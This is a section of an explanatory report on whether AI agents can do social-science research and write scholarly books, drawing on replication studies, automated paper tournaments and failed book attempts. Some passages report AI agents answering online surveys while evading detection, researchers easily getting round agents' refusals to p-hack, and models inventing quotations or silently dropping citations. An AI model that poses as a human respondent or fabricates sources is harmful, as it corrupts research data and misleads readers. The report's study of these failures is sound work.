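### What automatic checking can catch

Programs are good at finding dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests web addresses, and the models used it to cut the share of dead links in their answers to below 1 per cent. For another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, the program could not determine whether the link worked, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

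Checking a bibliography is harder. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had a serious problem such as a wrong title or an identifier that led nowhere.

| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
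| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that missed the fewest fake references also flagged many real ones. At the false-alarm rate found in the test, RefChecker would flag about 200 works in a bibliography of 400 real ones. Badalova and Mayr blame the false alarms on errors in extracting references from PDFs, incomplete records and limited databases. An agent that kept its bibliography as structured data would avoid the first problem, but the other two could be worse for old books and for works in languages that the databases cover poorly.

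None of these tools checks whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. A second language model can do that if it has the full text. If the first draft has 45 unsupported claims, as in the best row of the earlier table, and the checker catches four out of five, nine would remain, far fewer than in the medical studies. The checker would be least reliable on claims about a whole book, because no single passage is enough to verify them.

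Omissions are harder still to catch, because there is no note to check. A program could list the works that the manuscript doesn't cite but most of the recent books on its topic do. That would catch a missing classic, but not a little-known work that matters only to this book.

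## Can AI systems do original social-science research?

Most of the work of writing a scholarly book goes beyond mastering the literature. AI agents can now do much of the middle of a research project, such as downloading data, fitting statistical models and drafting a paper around the results. They are weaker at choosing a question worth asking and judging whether the findings answer it.

### Finding a question

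The best experiments on AI research ideas come from computer science. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Some wrote proposals for projects, and others rated those proposals alongside an AI system's without knowing which were which. The raters gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. (The system repeated itself a great deal. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.)

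The advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned proposals to 43 specialists, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers again did not know where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell further for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several measures. Raters can tell from a proposal whether an idea is unusual much more easily than whether it will work.

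Some of the apparent novelty may also be borrowed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged sources behind 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts concluded that 24 per cent paraphrased existing work or took a substantial part of their method from it. Reviewers who are not told to look for such borrowing will often miss it.

These results all involve models from 2024 or early 2025, in a field where a few weeks of work can show whether an idea is good. No similar tests exist for book-length questions in social science, and they would be hard to arrange. For example, a panel that read a one-page summary of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* before it was published might well have called the idea obvious.

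In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) doubts that models can find such questions at all. He accepts that some discoveries are "in the air", as calculus was when Newton and Leibniz both arrived at it, but thinks many more come from one person's unusual reading, experiences and acquaintances, as with fractal geometry. If he is right, a system trained on everyone's reading lacks the narrow perspective that leads to many discoveries. But his argument is about where human ideas come from, and a system could reach equally good ones in another way. The drop after execution is better evidence that current systems don't reliably do this.

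### Getting evidence

Public data are the easiest evidence for an AI system to get. In Project APE, an experiment in automated economics at the University of Zurich, agents write policy evaluations from data that programs can download. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the system never simulates data, and switches to a different research question if it can't find the data it needs. This is a sensible precaution against fabrication, but it limits the system to questions that can be answered with existing data, whereas a scholar who finds no data on rent strikes may spend two years collecting them.

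The main obstacle to using AI in archival research is still that many documents haven't been scanned; reading handwriting is now a smaller problem. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries and colleagues (2024) had language models transcribe English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got between 5.7 and 7 per cent of characters wrong at the first attempt, and as few as 1.8 per cent when a model then corrected a draft. Even the lower rate leaves 36 errors on a page of 2,000 characters. These errors can look plausible because models tend to replace a strange word with a likely one. Wrong digits matter more than wrong letters in a document such as a plantation's account book. Newer models are better at transcription.

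AI can also conduct interviews fairly well. Geiecke and Jaravel (2024) built a system for open-ended interviews by text, and sociologists rated its transcripts as roughly comparable to those an average human expert would produce in the same format. Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A university department would struggle to pay trained staff for 2,000 hours of interviews, so a book based on several hundred conversations might be more feasible for an AI author than for a human one.

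Relying on text interviews limits what such a book could be about. A text interview captures none of the hesitation, surroundings or interruptions that a sociologist would note, and people who agree to talk to a chatbot for a fee are an unusual sample. Former cabinet ministers, undocumented workers and gang members usually talk to a researcher because someone they trust made the introduction. Studies of human subjects also normally need approval from an ethics committee, which will want a person to be responsible for the research.

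AI has made commercial surveys less trustworthy. The political scientist Sean Westwood found that AI agents can complete online surveys coherently and evade nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). A later study of actual survey responses, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16 per cent of 400 responses.

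Prolific, a company that sells survey samples, funded that study and built its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. The low figure may still be right, but it describes the recent past, and cheaper agents will make cheating more profitable. An AI author that commissioned an online survey in 2030 would, like a human author, have to show that its respondents weren't AI systems.

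A cheaper option is to replace human respondents with a language model. In silicon sampling, a researcher asks a model to answer as if it were a person with a certain age, income, religion and so on. *AI and Research Methods*, a chapter on how political scientists use language models, lists this among six applications. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared such answers from ChatGPT with a large American election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less than real ones, and the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later. The statistical relationships between answers, which usually matter more to social scientists than the averages, also often differed from those in the survey.

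Simulations are more accurate when they use material from real people. Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews and asked it to answer a standard social survey as each interviewee would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. This could help an author choose survey questions or fill small gaps. It can't show how the same people reacted to a rent freeze that happened after the interviews, which is the sort of thing a new book would be about.

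AI systems still can't do fieldwork. A language model could hire someone to work in an engine plant and then read that person's notes. But Burawoy's observations depended partly on operating a machine himself, and a worker hired to observe would be doing much of the research.

### Analysing the data

In January 2026, the political economist Andy Hall gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a paper he and three colleagues had published in 2020 on whether sending every voter a postal ballot affects turnout or helps either party. They had compared counties in California, Utah and Washington that adopted the policy at different times. Claude reproduced the original estimates, collected results from newer elections, reran the analysis and drafted a new paper in under an hour. Hall writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, an essay in a series funded by OpenAI,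 that the original had taken several months.

Hall told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that he gave Claude the old paper, its data and code, and a plan to start from. Claude was therefore extending somebody else's design, which is well short of full autonomy.

The result is unusually informative because Graham Straus, a doctoral student, checked it by collecting the new data himself. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports that Claude correctly dated the policy in 29 of 30 California counties, and that Straus at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth. For elections that both covered, their figures correlated at more than 0.999, but Claude missed some races for governor and senator in the other two states. In the main specification, Claude estimated the policy's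 effect on the Democratic vote at 0.3 percentage points, and Straus estimated it at 0.4.

Claude also misjudged when some California counties had universal postal voting. It counted a county as having the policy from the first election after it joined a particular state scheme, as the 2020 paper had done. But California sent a ballot to every registered voter in 2020 and later made this permanent, so from that year the study had no counties without the policy to use for comparison. Anyone who had voted in California would have known about the ballots. When Straus recoded the counties, the estimated effect on the Democratic vote rose to 0.9 points, three times Claude's figure, while the effect on turnout hardly changed. Straus and Hall don't list this among Claude's main errors, though it probably matters more than the missing races.

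Claude did worse when it went beyond the original design. It ignored a request to compare effects before and after 2018, crowded unrelated checks into one table, and described a different sample in the text than the one in its code. Straus and Hall judge these new analyses normal for published political science but generally not very good.

Other researchers have had similar or better results. One, who writes the newsletter Stats and Society, redid an AI-written study manually and found no errors. After a day working with OpenAI's Codex, the same researcher had a paper that seemed good enough for an average journal in the top quarter of the field, though this is one person's opinion of a paper they helped to make. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more formal comparison, in which teams checked whether published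 social-science results could be reproduced. The teams competed in 2024, before Claude Code existed, so the comparison probably understates what agents can do now.

Competent analysts also make different choices, and so do AI analysts. The magazine City Journal describes an experiment in which AI analysts given the same problem picked different methods, then often converged when researchers showed them leading papers to imitate. Both outcomes are awkward for an autonomous author, because different methods can produce different conclusions from the same data, and agreement that comes from imitation doesn't show that the method is correct.

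Deliberate manipulation seems less of a worry. Hall and his students tested whether agents would p-hack, that is, try analyses until one gave a statistically significant result. The agents mostly refused and even scolded the researchers, but the researchers could easily get around the refusals.

### From results to an argument

An automated project in finance shows that a fluent explanation can be worth little. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched company accounts for figures that predict share returns. Velikov writes in *Finance & Econometrics Applications* that they began with 30,000 candidate signals, kept the 95 that passed a set of statistical tests, and had language models write 380 papers about them, four per signal.

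Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that Novy-Marx and Velikov's study has appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a leading economics journal. The headline's claim applies mainly to the papers' form. The models gave the same signal a different name and economic theory in each version, with citations to match. Those theories can't all be the reason the signal works, and the data were not used to choose among them. Novy-Marx and Velikov presented their experiment partly as a warning about HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, which human authors also do, more slowly.

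The two professors did a large share of the work here, since they designed the search, the tests and the template. They also picked a topic that suits automation, because the question is the same in every paper and only the number changes. The chapters of a monograph can't share a template like this.

AI systems have been tested less on arguments that need no data. Hall reports an experiment in which the political philosopher Yascha Mounk had Claude write a political theory paper. Mounk gave one round of general comments on each section, for instance asking for John Stuart Mill's letters instead of the usual quotations, and had a draft in under two hours. He thought a serious journal could publish it after minor revisions. If he is right, AI can already write a theory paper at the directed level. But Mounk knew which of Mill's writings to ask for, and he was judging his own experiment, since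 no journal had judged the paper.

### How whole papers have fared

Project APE is the largest test of fully automated social science. According to a summary of its method, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposes the questions, fetches the data, writes the code and drafts the paper. Eleven other models from seven companies review the theory, tables, prose and code. Each paper then enters a tournament against other papers, including articles from leading economics journals.

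AI-written papers rarely beat human ones at first. In February 2026, they won 3.5 per cent of comparisons, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). By April, the average Elo rating was 1263 for 981 AI-written papers and 1743 for 41 human ones, according to Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026). Under the usual Elo formula, that 480-point gap means a typical AI paper would beat a typical human one about 6 per cent of the time.

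The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage in two ways. The human papers come from journals that reject most of what good economists send them, so an AI paper that loses to them could still be publishable somewhere. The AI's average also covers almost everything the system produced, whereas the 41 human papers had already passed a strict selection. The best few of the 981 would better show what the system can do, provided it could pick them out itself.

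All these verdicts come from a language model, recently Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is a small one. The organisers chose a judge from a different company than the author's, and they swap the order of the papers to remove any preference for the first. Still, the judge may recognise a well-known article, or reward the marks of a good paper where a specialist would notice that the question is dull. AI reviewers often disagree, too. Anand, in *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, looked at a Stanford conference for AI-authored work, where three AI systems reviewed 315 papers and gave wildly different scores. (Anand used AI for that analysis as well.)

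Accounts differ on how much humans contributed to the APE papers. Big Muddy Blog says that each paper needed some initial human input. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an analysis of 651 of the papers and calls them fully automated, with no human guidance. The project may have changed between the two accounts, or the writers may differ on what counts as human input.

Zampa used the tournament to ask whether agents do better on familiar ground. He converted 1.67 million economics abstracts into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. For each paper *i*, he found the 100 closest abstracts and calculated

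*S*ᵢ = (1/100) Σⱼ exp((*s*ᵢⱼ − 1)/*τ*)

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between paper *i* and abstract *j*, which is 1 if their vectors point in exactly the same direction, and *τ* sets how quickly an abstract's weight falls as it becomes less similar. A high score means many people have written about nearly the same thing. AI papers with higher scores did better in the tournament, but he found no such pattern for human papers.

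This fits the idea that agents depend on common templates. But the judge is also a language model and may score familiar topics higher, and 41 human papers are too few to rule out a similar pattern in human work, as Zampa acknowledges. If he is right, the finding suggests that AI would have trouble writing a monograph, which has to contribute something that the hundred most similar works do not.

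The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, proposes ideas in computer science, runs experiments and writes them up. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the company selected three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Human reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Even if each paper had only a 30 per cent chance, there would be a 66 per cent chance of at least one being accepted. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

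A tougher test is to have AI research judged by people who have already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

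Reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One found the choice of experiments bizarre. The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of them expected that to happen. Humans intervened three times during the runs, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

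The agents failed through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half the model budget unspent. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The researchers analysed the logs and did not find the agents hiding or misrepresenting results. If anything, the agents were too ready to give up an appealing finding and report that nothing had worked.

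| Papers | Judge | Result | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project APE, 981 in economics | One language model | About 6% expected wins against articles from leading journals | Designed the system; accounts differ on the rest |
| AI Scientist, 3 in computer science | Workshop reviewers | 1 of 3 above the threshold | Chose which papers to submit |
| Zochi, 1 on language technology | Conference reviewers | Accepted | Prepared the manuscript and helped to answer reviewers |
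| Claude Opus 4.8, 2 in machine learning | Authors of papers on the same questions | Both rejected | Set the questions; intervened three times |

Two rejections are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They also had their own answers to the questions, so some might prefer their own approach to a reasonable alternative. That would hardly explain a score of 1 out of 6, or prose that one reviewer called "dense and heavily hedged". Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same faults appeared. More capable models have come out since, but nobody has reported giving them the same test.

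Machine learning research ought to be easier for an AI agent than social science, because the agent can run its own machine learning experiments in an afternoon but can't rerun historical events.

### The dispute among social scientists

Results like Hall's divided social scientists in early 2026. The political scientist Alexander Kustov made the boldest case for AI. According to a summary of his *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI* (2026), agents can already do most research tasks better than the average professor worldwide, and can produce a manuscript in a few hours for about $100. Hall had suggested that one academic could write thousands of empirical papers a year, according to Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. Westwood called the academic paper "a dead format". *Can AI Do Social Science Research?* (Oh, 2026), a student's chronicle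 of the quarrel, summarises his reasoning that the science lies in the question, the plan and the analysis, and that the thirty pages around them are packaging.

Some of their support came from former doubters. Pepinsky spent a year looking mostly for things AI couldn't do, then called Claude Code a game-changer in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026).

Cohen objects that a finished paper can hide how little its author found out. To test this, he pretended to be his wife, a specialist in early childhood programmes, and asked Claude to compare child-care policies across American states using 232 statutes and regulations. Within minutes it wrote a report using its own categories, such as staff ratios, group sizes and rules about sleep. Cohen thought he was close to a decent review article. His wife found the facts mostly right but the conclusions clumsy and too broad. She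 knew that what happens in child-care centres can differ from what state rules require, and the report didn't allow for that.

The experiment is informal, and a few prompts cannot show what a carefully built system could do. A better agent would have looked for the published studies of how centres apply the rules. Yet the fault resembles the one in Claude's treatment of California's ballots. In both cases the data were accurate, but the system did not account for what they left out. More searching helps only if someone has written down the missing information.

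Other critics think the ordinary journal article wasn't worth much, though they don't deny that AI can write one. Karpf (2026), in *Can AI Replace Social Science Researchers?*, agrees that the journal article is probably finished as the main unit of academic work. He blames a system that rewards quantity, and tells colleagues who feel outclassed by Claude Code that they have stopped asking interesting questions. The political theorist Matthew Cole, quoted in Oh's chronicle, was harsher and took Westwood's post as a confession that quantitative scholars write papers they don't want to read.

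So the two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, according to a summary, Kustov answers complaints about AI "slop" by saying that scholars were publishing slop long before AI. This is a fair objection to holding AI to a higher standard than people, and the error rates in human citations support it. But it doesn't show that AI can do good work, and matching the average professor in the world is a lower standard than matching an established scholar.

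Kustov's evidence also concerns tasks more than projects. Claude wrote his post, for example, but from theses he had already published on social media. Hall is enthusiastic about AI but reports much the same division of labour. He expected it to shrink his laboratory and instead hired more than ten research fellows, because he found that people had to supply the ideas and the judgement. He says current models are not very good at research because they drift when an analysis is new and overlook obvious data. On the night of a Texas primary, his team made money on prediction markets using its own model and a dashboard built by Claude Code, while fully autonomous agents trading the same markets produced nothing useful.

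Such failures sometimes reflect poor use of the tools. The researcher Rex Douglass, in Oh's account, goes further and says that scholars who list what AI can't do are mostly revealing their own lack of skill. That is harder to believe of Kirgis and colleagues, who ran pilots, rewrote the agents' instructions to encourage exploration, provided AI reviewers and tried a second company's software. Better scaffolding might still help, but it would have to supply the judgement that the agents lacked.

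Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* argues that scholars gain expertise by doing the research themselves, and that multiplying the output a hundredfold misses the point. This argument concerns whether universities should automate research, not what AI could write, but a book-writing system also needs to gain expertise as it works. By the third year of a project, a scholar reads documents differently because of what they read in the first two. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever an agent learns has to fit into its notes and its context window.

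Social scientists who use these tools also seem to distinguish between publishing papers and advancing knowledge. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, found in a survey that researchers were more optimistic about AI helping them write publishable papers than about its effects on social science as a whole.

### From an article to a book

Many of the successes so far use a standard method and official statistics to estimate the effect of a policy that changed at different times in different places. An agent can learn this design from thousands of published examples. A monograph has no equivalent template, because its author has to decide what the chapters are, which ones need their own evidence, and what they prove together.

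It also has to be right several times over. Suppose an agent can produce a sound chapter-length study 80 per cent of the time. The chance that six independent chapters are all sound is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. A system that could recognise its bad chapters and redo them would do far better. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers did object to the drafts, round after round, and the agents couldn't turn the objections into better research. (Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers would have approved of a good one.)

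The tendency to settle early would do even more harm in a book. Melissa Darby was able to write about a hoax because she hadn't committed to her first workable topic. An agent that settles on its approach five hours into a six-day project might, at the same proportion, settle on the argument of a 3,500-hour book after about 120 hours, with most of the reading still to come.

Books leave more room for error in some respects. An economics article can fail because of one weak comparison, whereas a book can support its claim with several imperfect kinds of evidence. Six days is a short time for open-ended research, but an agent writing a book could have months. In that time it could write and abandon drafts for a few dollars each, while a professor would lose a year of work on each one.

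The evidence for books of synthesis and theory may be the easiest for AI to get, but agents have so far matched careful human work most closely in quantitative analysis. Hall thinks AI is much worse at interpretive, historical and theoretical work than at anything it can count. An agent can check a regression by rerunning it, but it has no comparable way to check whether its theory of the state is stale. The first AI-written monograph to persuade specialists may therefore be a quantitative study of public data on a well-researched topic, closer to Bartels's *Unequal Democracy* than to anything by Tilly or Hirschman. The agent's main difficulty would be finding something new to say.

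## What have attempts at whole books shown?

Nobody has yet publicly shown an AI system writing a scholarly book that specialists accept. People have made books with AI, but most are poor tests of whether AI can write such a book, either because a person did much of the work or because nobody independent judged the result.

### Early books

Springer Nature published *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019), a survey of research written by Beta Writer, a program the publisher had developed with researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt. The book covers more than 150 articles in 247 pages. According to *Springer Nature publishes its first machine-generated book* (2019), the program selected articles from the publisher's platform, grouped similar ones into chapters and sections, summarised them, and linked its extracts to the sources.

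The publisher deliberately left the text unedited, so the book comes close to being written without human help. Chemistry World found that large passages read well but others were garbled, such as one saying that a mixture of materials "makes attempting to investigation the properties of polymer electrolytes correctly". Current models no longer write like that. The more lasting limitation is that the book has no argument. It reports what 150 articles found, but readers have to work out for themselves what the findings show as a whole.

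In 2023, the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz gave himself 30 days to write *Who Makes the NBA?*, a popular book about basketball statistics. Gans reports that ChatGPT wrote the code, made every chart and helped with some of the text, and that Stephens-Davidowitz reviewed the code closely. Stephens-Davidowitz said that work which used to take three months now took three hours or less. Counting only working hours, that is about 1/150 of the time. The book is evidence only for the assisted level, because he chose the questions and checked the answers.

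A year later, the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a literature textbook that Zrinka Stahuljak had made by giving her notes to an AI platform. According to Futurism's *Professor Says Her Garbled AI Textbook Was a Huge Success*, other academics mocked the book, whose AI-generated cover contained words such as "Evoolitun". Stahuljak replied that she had edited the text carefully and that her students were more engaged. Even an excellent textbook built from a professor's notes wouldn't show that AI could write an expert-level scholarly book.

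### A philosopher who did not exist

A group led by Andrea Colamedici, the head of the publisher Tlon, produced *Hypnocracy* with AI. It came out in Italian around the turn of 2025 under the name of an invented Chinese philosopher, Jianwei Xun. The book argues that power now works by multiplying stories until people have no fixed point from which to judge them, and the group produced it as a demonstration of that thesis. Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, calls it an immediate bestseller and says that several translations followed. According to eWeek, the Italian magazine L'Espresso discovered that Xun did not exist when it tried to arrange an interview with him in April 2025.

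This was an accidental blind test, because early readers had no reason to suspect AI. But Colamedici's own company published the book, so its acceptance is no evidence of quality. His group's share of the thinking is also unclear, and the book belongs somewhere between the directed and assisted levels. In *Authored Intelligence*, Cooley (2025) writes that the book extended a thesis familiar to readers of Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). Extending a familiar thesis can be respectable scholarship, but it is a modest achievement for a book received as the work of a new thinker.

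Some publishers wanted the book because of how it was made. Philosophie magazine bought the French rights after the book's origin and reception astonished its editors, according to the summary of Lacroix (2025), *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*. In February 2026 the academic publisher Polity Press issued a sequel, Xun (2026), *Prompt Thinking*, under the same invented name. The sequel is openly a collaboration between humans and AI, and its author's biography describes a "hybrid philosophical entity".

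An academic publisher has accepted a book that AI partly wrote, but it's a weak precedent for a monograph. The book has 162 small pages, perhaps 40,000 words, and its subject is how to think with AI, so AI's role in writing it is part of the appeal. Publishers would probably be less interested in a partly AI-written book about postwar rent control.

### A dissertation in four days

The attempt closest to the claim came in February 2025, when Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, tested whether OpenAI's new Deep Research system could write a doctoral dissertation. He asked whether humanity can survive a "polycrisis", in which environmental, political and technological crises make one another worse. Four days later he had 400 pages, which at 250 to 300 words a page is as long as a monograph. The result was a synthesis that compared the present with the Black Death, the upheavals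 of the seventeenth century and the world wars.

*Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, published in The Future of Being Human, describes how Maynard used AI to write a dissertation. He first asked for the whole dissertation in a single prompt. This failed twice because the system did only enough research for a report of 10 to 20 pages. He then had it do the background research and write a roadmap and chapter outline, which he supplied again when he asked for each chapter.

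Maynard says his only input was the initial questions, some light prompts and a bit of editing. He still supplied more than a topic, because one of his three sub-questions was how the present crisis resembles and differs from earlier periods of history, and that comparison became a large part of the dissertation. The attempt therefore belongs near the top of the directed level.

The result amazed Maynard, but he was clear that it was not a PhD dissertation. The citations and bibliography were bad, and the system relied on easily accessible websites, at one point including Goodreads, where the public reviews books. He also found the text repetitive and unoriginal in many places, and wasn't sure that a single argument ran through it. These faults fall under four of the six criteria for a publishable book, and a thesis is supposed to meet a lower standard than a book.

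He also asked Deep Research how original the dissertation was. The answer was about 70 per cent, with the caveat that earlier scholars had already documented the main arguments well. A system's grade for its own work is weak evidence, and no outside examiner read the dissertation.

Deep Research was a first-generation product, and newer agents are much better at some of this, especially citations. Maynard's later test, described in The Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, gives a hint of their progress. He had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, write a paper that extended his own research. He knew the subject well enough to judge whether the paper contributed anything, and was very impressed. But he found it hard to read, so he edited it line by line. Fable and several other AI models then rated his version much worse than the original.

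Maynard doesn't believe them. If he is right, AI judges could approve of a book that specialists struggle to finish. But he was judging his own editing, and has since asked readers to compare the two versions.

### Drafts that fell apart

Others got promising material from AI but lost it when they tried to turn it into a finished work. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025) used the same OpenAI product for a project on how people spend their time. At first it helped by suggesting relevant work the contributor hadn't known about. The project was almost ready to release when the contributor noticed the references were incomplete. After that, each draft seemed to lose more material and to be worse written than the last.

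When challenged, the system attributed the failure to an "illusion of continuity" in models with long context windows. Models' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, so that explanation needs separate evidence. But the losses fit the earlier warning that a model can drop citations without flagging it when it rewrites a finished report.

The newsletter Futurebraining gives an undated account of a similar disappointment. Its three writers were preparing a workbook on using AI and had already written or recorded most of the content as blog posts, interviews and talks. They gave several leading models this material, a proposed index and detailed instructions, and asked for a first draft.

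The models wrote fluently, but whole chapters went off topic or went missing, references disappeared, and carefully written articles became bullet points. Fixing one chapter did not update the chapters that depended on it. The authors gave up on the 30,000-word draft because checking and correcting it would have taken longer than writing a new one.

The result is striking because the authors had supplied the content and the models still failed to organise it. But this was a single trial, and the authors accept that they may have missed a better tool or way of prompting. They also asked for the whole workbook in one step. An agent that planned it and wrote it section by section would probably have lost fewer chapters, but it might still have struggled to decide how three people's ideas fitted together.

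### Two books with invented quotations

In March 2026 Matt Goodwin, a British commentator and former professor who had just stood for parliament for Reform UK, self-published *Suicide of a Nation*, a book on immigration and Islam. The journalist Andy Twelves pointed out quotations from Cicero, Friedrich Hayek and James Burnham that do not appear in their published works. In *MattGPT*, Wright (2026) could not trace other quotations attributed to the lexicographer Noah Webster and the historian Christopher Lasch. Of the book's 12 references, Wright counted five to Goodwin's own newsletter and three that indicated ChatGPT as the source.

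Wright also found more ordinary errors, of a kind that authors made long before chatbots existed. For example, the Daily Telegraph had reported what the health service spent on translation and interpretation, but Goodwin wrote that the money was spent "solely" on translation.

Goodwin first denied using AI and then said he had used it responsibly, according to Green in *AI Doesn't Have To Ruin Publishing*. The Independent's *Reform's Matt Goodwin admits using AI to help write his new book* (2026) reports him arguing that it is fine for authors to use AI to obtain data if they check it against the original sources. Siddell (2026), in *Matt Goodwin and Andy Twelves caught in fiery clash*, describes a television debate in which he stood by the book and said it had taken him four months to write. He said he had avoided mainstream publishers because "woke activists" had captured them. He also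 said he had put the text through five AI detectors, and that one rated only 2.2 per cent of it as AI-generated.

That figure doesn't show whether the quotations are real. A detector estimates whether AI wrote the prose, and an author can write a whole chapter himself around a quotation that a chatbot invented. In a post that The London Economic reproduced, Twelves complained that Goodwin's written response had left the quotations unexplained, and Wright made the same point. Both are hostile to Goodwin's politics, but that has no bearing on whether Cicero wrote a sentence, and Goodwin could settle the matter by citing the passages the quotations come from.

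Steven Rosenbaum admitted errors in *The Future of Truth*, his book about what AI is doing to truth. An imprint of BenBella Books, an independent publisher, released it in May 2026. The New York Times checked parts of the book and found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations, according to *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report.

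The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words Rosenbaum attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books weren't in it and got her science wrong. Meredith Broussard did make the remark attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. Half of a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre was real. He thought the other half was consistent with his work but didn't believe he had ever used the phrase.

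Rosenbaum replied that the errors were accidental and that he took full responsibility. He said that his acknowledgements had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and that he was working with his editors on corrections. He added that if the episode was a warning about AI-assisted research, that was why he had written the book. He did not think the errors diminished the questions the book raised.

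Neither book is strong evidence of the best an AI system could do, because both are popular works by human authors and an automatic check of the quotations would have caught most of the errors. It is more worrying for a publisher that the false quotations in Rosenbaum's book got into print even though it had an editor, a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner and praise from prominent journalists. Disclosure didn't help either, since readers who knew that he had used AI could not tell which quotations to distrust.

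### A textbook author's verdict

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, started a textbook on training language models in 2024 and worried that AI would make it obsolete before it was published. He finished it in 2026, more confident that it would last. He says in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* that AI wrote well under 1 per cent of the text, and that it can save an author only 10 to 20 per cent of the effort.

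Lambert found the models excellent at small, well-defined jobs. GPT-5.5 Pro found minor errors across a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude was a good editor when he was stuck. But when he asked for a whole chapter, he got confusing wording, muddled organisation and random conceptual mistakes. The subject was how people train these models, so they should have handled it well.

Lambert's explanation is that developers can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically checking its answers and rewarding the correct ones, which has greatly reduced the compounding errors models used to make in those fields. Developers have no such check for whether a chapter is well organised. He also thinks that authors create knowledge when they work out the basic structure of a book, and that models are far behind at this. If both points are right, progress in mathematics and programming is a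 poor guide to progress in writing monographs.

He expects human authors to still produce the best textbooks in two to five years (2028 to 2031), but isn't sure about later years. This is less pessimistic about the claim than it sounds, because the best textbooks are a higher standard than a publishable book and his forecast stops five years before the end of 2036. He also says most people use models badly, by accepting the first answer. Making a model work for a long time and consult other models as judges should give better results, but he doesn't report trying this for a whole book.

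### The experiment nobody has reported

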